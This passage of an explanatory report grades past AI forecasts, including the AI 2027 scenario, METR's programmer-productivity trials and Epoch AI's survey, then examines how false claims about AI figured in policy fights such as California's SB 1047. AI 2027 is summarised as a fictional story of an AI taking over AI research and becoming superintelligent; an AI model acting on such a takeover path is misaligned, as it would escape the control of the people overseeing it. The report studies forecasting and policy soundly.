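Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this as false "in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Amodei's claim is imprecise because he didn't specify whose code he meant. In February 2026, five months after his deadline, METR (2026) mentioned that Anthropic's Claude Code had written about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That figure covers only one AI tool and misses code that people copy from a chat window, so AI's true share was higher, but it would have to be more than 20 times higher for the forecast to be right.

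Amodei was right about the direction. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), which uses data from more than 500 companies, describes programmers across whole organisations who now frequently review and maintain code that AI first wrote. DX is a vendor with an interest in the subject. Because programmers still do this work, Amodei's 90% figure wouldn't have meant that they had only a tenth of their work left, even if it had been correct.

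Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor calls this prediction mostly false but notes that it is hard to grade because AI's abilities are uneven. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". Anyone who predicts the same event every year will be right once if it ever happens, so being right that once won't show that they knew anything.

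In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that it had not replaced a single radiologist. This doesn't quite test Hinton's prediction, since software can read some scans better than a doctor without replacing anyone. But a student who followed his advice would have given up a career in which hospitals still needed people. Hinton was a leading expert on neural networks, but he had little insight into how hospitals would use them. His error is a good reason to be careful with the dates he gives today, though it doesn't make his warnings about loss of control false.

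### AI 2027, graded by its authors

AI 2027 is a detailed story, published in April 2025, about a fictional company whose AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of its authors, says they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The timing was close to lead author Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

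It makes more sense to ask how fast events are moving compared with the story in *AI 2027* than whether every detail happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as in the story. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65.

That figure depends on how the scores are averaged. The individual predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power. Although the authors were grading themselves and had reason to be generous, they averaged within categories first so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which lowered their score.

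One of the largest misses in AI 2027 was its forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. AI 2027 also gave its fictional company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, whereas the leading American companies turned out to be within about two months of each other. Its revenue forecast was closer, as OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. AI 2027 also predicted that early agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which was broadly accurate.

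A forecaster's grade can depend heavily on which version of a prediction is checked. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the forecasters' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error. Supporters and critics could therefore cite different figures for the same AI models.

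A new grading of AI 2027 in August 2026 put AI progress at roughly 70–90% of the pace the story predicted, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. AI may have been catching up with the story, but the new grading also left out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The poor result on SWE-bench Verified therefore no longer counted, which probably explains some of the improvement.

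AI 2027 was least accurate about how people would react. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring computing power by mid-2026. Its authors think they would have heard if this had happened. The scenario's biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although the authors wonder whether they chose a poor survey question to measure it.

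Kokotajlo had made predictions about AI before AI 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the scenario, praises a 2021 post in which he described the next five years, but also lists its errors. He expected two developments later than they happened. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024, and AI won at Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted. He also predicted an increase in AI-written propaganda that failed to appear.

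### How far test scores rose, and what they leave out

The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's review predicted the best scores that AI would reach on five tests by the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it, and most had no more than a few years' experience in AI, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform human workers at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

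| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

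Much of the rise in mathematics came from a single model, OpenAI's o3, which had scored 24% on FrontierMath before many of the forecasters answered. A forecast of 40% was therefore less bold than it looks next to the starting score of 2%. The forecasters still did well, since anyone who expected a stall would have been wrong on every test.

Progress continued to surprise some forecasters in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January prediction about time horizons seemed too cautious by early March. The author had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author first counted this prediction as a failure, but then found the evidence more ambiguous.

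Higher scores alone don't show how useful AI is. RE-Bench was designed to track the automation of AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks are unusually tidy, with quick feedback and little happening at once. A researcher at an AI company works with millions of lines of code and colleagues who change their minds. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that the tests themselves can be faulty. A review found that invalid questions ranged from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of another, GSM8K. Success on the Arena leaderboard may also come partly from developers adapting their models to that site.

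The forecasters' results outside the tests were mixed. They predicted about half the revenue that the three companies ended up with, which suggests that customers found AI more useful than even these enthusiasts had expected. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and OpenAI did so. Epoch AI notes that another study found superforecasters and biology experts making a similar mistake, drastically underestimating how much AI could help non-experts with biology. But the forecasters overestimated how quickly the public would become alarmed, as AI 2027 did. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

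### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Programming ought to be where AI is most useful, since models do well on coding tests and software can catch many of their errors. METR tested this in a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code each. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers used the equivalent of a coin flip to decide whether they could use AI for each one. The measure was the change in average completion time:

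change = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A task that took programmers 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 with it. Before starting, they had expected it to take 76 minutes with AI, while economists expected 61 and machine learning experts 62. Even after doing the work themselves, the programmers believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes.

The result applies to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. Only 44% of them had previously used Cursor, the main AI code editor in the trial. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might help in other settings and that later models might speed up the same people. The estimated increase in completion time also had a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%. People who cite the trial as proof that AI is useless for programming ignore these limits.

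METR began an updated trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original. Those 10 took 18% less time with AI and the newcomers 4% less, but in both cases the margin of error included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The results therefore tended to leave out the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the true speedup was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

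Surveys give much bigger numbers. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR doubts the size of these estimates. Its own staff, who knew that programmers had misjudged the effect in the trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

Data on what programmers produce doesn't rely on their memory, but it has other limitations. Epoch AI studied 41 people working on the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated how many hours of work each person's daily output represented. The share of days worth at least 12 hours rose from 7.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The rise is smaller when measured from the project's first few weeks, when the share was 14.9%. Epoch AI stresses that this is not causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same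 work would have taken without AI. People who build a coding agent are also likely to be unusually good at using one.

Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that the amount of code is growing but a smaller share of it reaches users, and that the success rate of builds (automatic attempts to assemble and check a program) has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low. This is what one would expect if programmers could write code faster than their colleagues and test systems could check it, though it doesn't prove that AI wrote the code that failed. AI has probably made many programmers faster since early 2025, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

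### Knowledge or luck

One correct prediction can't show whether a forecaster understood the subject, so it helps to look at the reasons behind it. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Ajeya Cotra's earlier model of AI progress. She was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power their money would buy. But she assumed that better methods would make training 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by less than 4, while 200% a year multiplies it by 243. She knew a lot about data centres, but her overall forecast failed because of her efficiency estimate, which she had said was the number she was least sure of.

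Kokotajlo's newest forecast could fail in the same way. He tries to predict when AI will be so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. His simplest method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

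With his median guesses of 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the uplift needed and five months for the doubling time, the answer is about 21 months. If today's uplift is 4, the average from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, the answer falls to 13 months. If it is 1.04, his rough lower bound, the answer rises to 44 months. The answer therefore depends heavily on today's uplift, which METR has had great trouble measuring. Uncertainty about uplift has already affected the grading of AI 2027. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, someone replying for the graders explained that uplift had scored only 17%, mostly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

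Kokotajlo finds it reassuring that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons give similar dates. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but he and his co-authors chose the inputs for all three forecasts and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Marcus's record suggests that he knows a good deal about where AI systems fail but very little about when markets will fall. Musk and Amodei run AI companies and see models before the public does, but the dates they predicted were still inaccurate. They may have been overconfident or had reasons to sound optimistic. The volunteer forecasters did best when they could extrapolate from past scores. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on AI's effects in the world partly because they had less data.

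Experts have also changed their long-range forecasts so much that the earlier ones deserve little trust. According to a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, the median expert date for AGI moved from around 2060 to around 2033 in six years. Accurate one-year predictions don't show whose long-range forecast is best. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 test scores about as well as those who expected it later.

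## Have misconceptions about AI changed laws and policy?

False claims about AI have reached the White House and the British Parliament, and some probably contributed to changes in the wording of a California bill. There is much less evidence that they affected whether a law passed. Demonstrating such an effect would require showing that the claim was false, that decision-makers heard or repeated it, and that they would have decided differently without it. Campaigners on both sides usually show only that the claim was false.

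| Claim | Was it false? | Did policymakers hear or repeat it? | Did it change the outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers can now see how AI models reach their answers (2023) | Yes | Yes, in Washington and London | No sign of it |
| A California bill could send developers to prison for failing to foresee misuse (2024) | Yes | Yes | Perhaps the bill's wording, probably not the veto |
| A data centre in Chile would need over 1,000 times as much water as the local population (2025) | Yes | Not documented | No, the main decisions came earlier |
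| Language models can't replicate human creative and critical thinking (publishers' rules, 2026) | Too vague to settle | Publishers wrote it themselves | Unknown |

### The claim that researchers had opened the black box

People call a language model a black box because engineers can read every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. In November 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told President Biden in an open letter that recent advances had "resolved" this problem. The firm told the British Parliament the same. In December one of its partners, Martin Casado, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum, writing that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

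Casado was defending open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change. He compared them to ordinary open software, where thousands of programmers can read each line and find the flaws. But a model's abilities are in its weights, which are billions of numbers, and nobody can find a flaw by reading them. The comparison would work only if researchers had learned to interpret those numbers, so his argument depended heavily on the false claim that they had.

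*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects reactions to the statement. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team studying the inner workings of models, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he hadn't proofread it and called the sentence "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to make the firm look bad, but Carmack and Casado were admitting that a claim they had made themselves was wrong.

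The same page describes research from a year later, when many models said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce looked inside a small model and found strong activity in places associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. If the numbers are read as dates or verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. The work was impressive, but it explained only one mistake in one small model.

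A writer in Tech Policy Press objects to the "black box" label for a different reason, accusing Amodei of using it for myth-making. The writer argues that engineers know how these systems work, but accepts that nobody can precisely edit a model's connections. The argument is fair as a description of training and of how a model computes each token, but the concession about editing means it doesn't support a16z's position.

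Policymakers received the claim, and the best evidence of how they responded is the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which cites a16z's evidence several times. The committee quoted the firm's warning against a government-protected cartel of large AI companies, and it asked the government to guard against companies shaping the rules to suit themselves. But it didn't accept the technical claim. It noted that people typically describe how a model reaches an answer as a black box, and it gave the difficulty of interpreting models as one reason for doubting how soon models should do high-stakes work. It also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

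A Cambridge professor and the Open Markets Institute gave warnings about competition similar to a16z's, so even the committee's concern about competition can't be attributed to a16z alone. Tina Stowell, who chaired the committee, later told the government to avoid policies that "limit open source AI development", according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*. a16z wanted this too, but her stated concern was small companies and competition, and that concern doesn't depend on whether anyone can see inside a model.

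There is even less evidence that Casado's sentence influenced policy in Washington. Biden had signed his executive order on AI shortly before the letter. The Senate AI Working Group heard from more than 150 experts in its forums, and nobody has traced a provision or a vote to the sentence. Casado gave no data to support it, though he complained in the same statement that people who warn of human extinction offer "minimal or no data" and could push lawmakers into misguided regulation. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor anyone who signed the letter has asked either government to correct the record.

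### Whether SB 1047 would have sent developers to prison

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 is a better test, because lawmakers amended the bill while people were arguing about it. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, or more than $10 million on altering one. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Zvi Mowshowitz summarised most of these requirements as having a policy, telling the state what it is and following it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the version that passed set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

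Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter saying that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim had some basis, since a draft of the bill in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* required developers to certify "under penalty of perjury" that they were complying, and perjury is a crime. But in California a person commits perjury only by stating something they know to be false. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that a developer who honestly but wrongly judged a model to be safe would not have committed perjury.

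The prison claim was therefore false, though a narrower worry was reasonable. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mentions a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could have used the perjury clause against developers. a16z said the bill would create "civil and in some cases criminal liability", which was literally true. Wiener called this misleading because it didn't explain that only people who deliberately lied to the government risked criminal charges.

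Wiener's letter correcting other people's errors about his bill seems to contain an error too. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, the bill originally allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, and lawmakers later removed that power by amendment. Some of his supporters also exaggerated the bill's focus on existential risk. Astral Codex Ten, which published an anonymous account from their side, describes the bill's purpose as reducing the risk of existential catastrophes, but the bill also covered cyberattacks that caused $500 million in damage, which would not be existential.

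The opponents' other claims varied in quality. a16z said that developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models to cause the harms listed in the bill. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it explicitly distinguished from full or practical certainty. Critics also said that the bill would burden start-ups, though few start-ups spend $100 million training a model.

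The bill's opponents had a better case on open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would devastate it because developers can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener replied that the bill had never required this. Brookings found that one part of the text limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but another applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Lawmakers later added the missing words, so someone could have honestly misread the earlier version.

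Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, traces how some of the claims spread. Several members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would make companies follow guidance that NIST, a federal standards agency, hadn't yet produced. The bill's supporters answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill didn't require this and that NIST had released guidance in July. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then cited both the members of Congress and Li when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members in its own letter. Some of the bill's respected opponents were therefore repeating the same arguments, not adding new ones. Lovely adds that Li didn't disclose a16z's investment in her company.

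Lovely calls a16z's claims lies. That would require evidence that the firm knew they were false, but the article mostly shows that they were false or misleading. It also doesn't show that Li, Pelosi or the members of Congress repeated the claim about prison.

### What changed before the veto, and why Newsom vetoed the bill

The false claims probably affected the wording of SB 1047. Brookings thinks the misreading about proof likely contributed to lawmakers' decision to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Courts have applied "reasonable care" for hundreds of years, so the change made the law more predictable, but it probably required less of developers. Lawmakers also replaced the perjury clause with ordinary civil liability for lying to the state. Brookings doubts this made much difference, because prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury and convictions are rarer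 still.

The most important amendment can be explained without any misunderstanding of the bill. Anthropic asked lawmakers to stop the attorney general from suing before a critical harm had happened or was imminent, and they agreed. According to Brookings, this change greatly weakened the bill's protections.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. By then the bill no longer contained the perjury clause, so the claim about prison no longer applied. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous. This objection is nearly the opposite of the complaint about start-ups, and it shows that he understood which models the bill covered.

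He also complained that the bill didn't consider whether a company used its system in high-risk settings, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, as quoted by The Decoder. A supporter could answer that a model that writes shopping lists may also be able to help with a cyberattack. People who have read the bill correctly can disagree about whether to regulate models or their uses.

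Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he didn't give publicly. Lovely reports that a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and urged voters to oppose the bill. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a reply to Wiener, a16z argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the United States' lead in AI. Newsom could have agreed with those forecasts, or worried about losing the industry's support, without believing anything false about the bill's text. Fortune (2024) reports that after the veto, Casado called SB 1047 the worst of the AI bills because it made developers liable, which he compared to policing software developers.

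California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, with Anthropic's support. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers cut the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that developers made reasonably and in good faith, among other changes. The exemption directly addresses the fear behind the prison claim, although lawmakers may have added it for other reasons.

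### A thousandfold error about water

Data centres can use a lot of water for cooling, and the amount is easy to get wrong because documents switch between litres, gallons and cubic metres. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI, that a data centre Google had planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, would need more than a thousand times as much water as the district's population. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, found that the comparison mixed up litres and cubic metres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the residents' consumption looked 1,000 times smaller than it was. Hao published a correction.

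The original figure, that the data centre would need a thousand times as much water as the residents of Cerrillos, was impossible. Google's plan allowed the data centre up to 169 litres a second, or about 14.6 million litres a day. Cerrillos has about 88,000 residents, so that comes to 166 litres a day per resident, which is a normal amount for home use. For the original figure to be correct, each resident would have had to use only about a sixth of a litre a day.

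The corrected comparison could still worry people. A data centre allowed to draw roughly as much water as everyone living around it is a serious concern during a long drought, even if it would normally use much less. Knowing that a single chatbot query needs little water doesn't help a town judge whether its own supply can cope.

The mistaken figure in Hao's book can't have decided what happened in Cerrillos, because the book came out in 2025. A Chilean environmental court had partly reversed Google's permit in early 2024, and Google said later that year that it would redesign the project. Campaigners elsewhere may have repeated the figure before Hao corrected it, but nobody has documented a planning decision that depended on it.

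Water is only one of the reasons people object to data centres. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025 worried about AI's electricity use, and few in the Annenberg survey expected AI to help with household bills. A council that rejects a data centre may have heard a wrong figure about water and a correct one about electricity at the same meeting. To find out which figure influenced the decision, researchers would have to compare what residents and officials said with the reasons the council gave, and check whether councils that had never heard the wrong figure decided differently.

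### What academic publishers' rules say about language models

Academic publishers' rules on AI are a more direct case, because the people who wrote the rules also wrote the disputed descriptions. Lin examined the AI policies of the academic journal publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA) as they were worded on 1 April 2026. He found traces of every misconception on his list of six except the idea that post-training is a removable filter.

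His strongest example is a statement, shared by SAGE and the APS, that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The statement doesn't specify any tasks a publisher could test, such as finding the flaw in an experiment or proposing a useful hypothesis. Lin objects that it treats creative and critical thinking as all or nothing. An editor who believed it might expect a model to be useless for checking an argument, and wouldn't learn which kinds of checking the model does badly.

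Some of Lin's other examples are less convincing. The APS warns that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin takes this to imply that a model can only produce words and can never be part of a system that looks things up and verifies them. But the APS says only that such text is possible, and HalluHard found that it is common, even when the model can search the web. SAGE similarly warns that "some" models might know nothing about events after a certain year. This remains true of models without a search tool, though Lin is right that many products now search for newer information.

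Lin's criticism of the rules on copying has the clearest practical consequence. SAGE and the APS warn that a model may reproduce substantial passages from existing sources. Lin accepts that this happens, but thinks authors are more likely to end up with an uncredited paraphrase, or with the structure of someone else's argument or method. An author who took the warning literally could run the text through a plagiarism checker, find no matching sentences, and still publish another scholar's idea as new. The warning may therefore draw attention away from the problem Lin thinks is more common.

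The APA tells authors that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin complains that this lumps together the model's weights, the current conversation, the company's logs and any outside databases, which may have different rules about access and storage. That distinction matters to a university negotiating a contract, but the APA's blunter warning is probably more useful to a researcher about to paste a patient's interview into a public chatbot.

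Lin compared the wording of the policies with how the systems work. He didn't compare which papers editors accepted or rejected under different wording, so nobody knows whether the misconceptions changed any decisions. Official documents can err by humanizing AI as well as by dismissing it. Lin also cites analyses that found metaphors treating models as people in UNESCO's guidance on generative AI.

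### Whether people who dismiss AI have a policy for it

An essayist in Transformer argues that dismissing AI is politically harmful, because if AI is fake, nobody needs to regulate it or prepare for it, and critics only have to expose the myth or wait for the bubble to burst. The exceptions the essayist names are Senator Bernie Sanders and Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who ran for Congress on a platform heavy on AI regulation.

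Sanders and Bores both have AI policies. Sanders has called for a halt to building new data centres, and he complained in The Guardian that Congress discusses AI far too little. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most powerful AI models, and told Transformer that constituents come to him worried about what AI can do. But neither man dismisses AI, so their records can't show whether dismissing it leaves people without a policy.

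Bender is a fairer test, since she rejects even the term "artificial intelligence". In "Resistance Isn't Denialism", she lists activists who organise against very large data centres, labour organisers who fight technology imposed on workers without their say, and artists who resist the use of their work. She also says she and others are helping to shape rules on data and labour that would bring the companies "to heel". This contradicts the essay's claim, at least in her case. People don't have to think a machine is intelligent to want a law about who owns its training data or whether a boss can use it to cut wages.

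A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Beliefs about AI seem to have affected which laws critics like Bender and safety advocates ask for, more than whether they ask for any. Someone convinced that AI systems can't do much has little reason to ask for shutdown tests or limits on what agents may do online, and Bender's list includes neither. That is a serious omission after the Hugging Face break-in. The safety advocates have a similar gap, since SB 1047 did nothing for an illustrator who loses work to an image generator.

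### What the public wants and what governments have done

Americans broadly favour regulating AI. Most people in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026 wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but the question didn't include a trade-off. In a 2025 Gallup survey that did include one, 80% preferred to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

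People can support regulation without trusting those who would write it. In the Washington AI Network's poll, when asked whether they trusted Congress or an AI company's chief executive more on AI regulation, about 40% of the public chose neither. General questions also hide disagreements over details. Someone who wants AI under human control could support SB 1047, prefer Newsom's idea of regulating risky uses, or want a law on a different issue, such as deepfakes.

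State lawmakers have proposed a growing number of AI bills. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who spoke alongside Casado at Fortune's event, counted 600 state bills on AI over the previous year and another 120 in Congress. She called this "a madness about AI regulation". a16z counted more than 1,000 state bills in 2025 and over 1,500 in the first months of 2026. The firm opposes many of these bills and has a reason to make the number sound alarming, and most bills never become law. Still, the increase began long before the summer's incidents, so they can't have started it.

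New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers must register from November 2026. At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of the largest developers from 2026.

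The accord falls well short of what most Americans told pollsters they wanted, which suggests that public opinion alone doesn't decide AI policy. Company lobbying is also an imperfect explanation, because Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, less than three weeks before it signed a voluntary accord. However, a company may ask for a national law hoping it will replace stricter state ones. Trump had his own reason to resist mandatory rules, having publicly promised never to "stifle" AI.

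Companies can influence policy without telling officials anything false. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said that officials who lack technical knowledge come to rely on a small group of experts from private companies. It cited reports that large technology companies were funding the salaries of congressional staff working on AI. It also noted a concern that people focused narrowly on catastrophic risk, often the models' own developers, were dominating the debate on AI safety.

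Researchers could separate these influences better by following a bill through each draft and recording who asked for each change, what reasons they gave, whether those reasons were true, and how voters felt about the provision at the time. They can already do a rough version of this with SB 1047. The false claims about proof and prison came before fairly small changes in wording, while Anthropic's request, which didn't depend on a false claim, led lawmakers to remove the state's power to sue before anyone was harmed.
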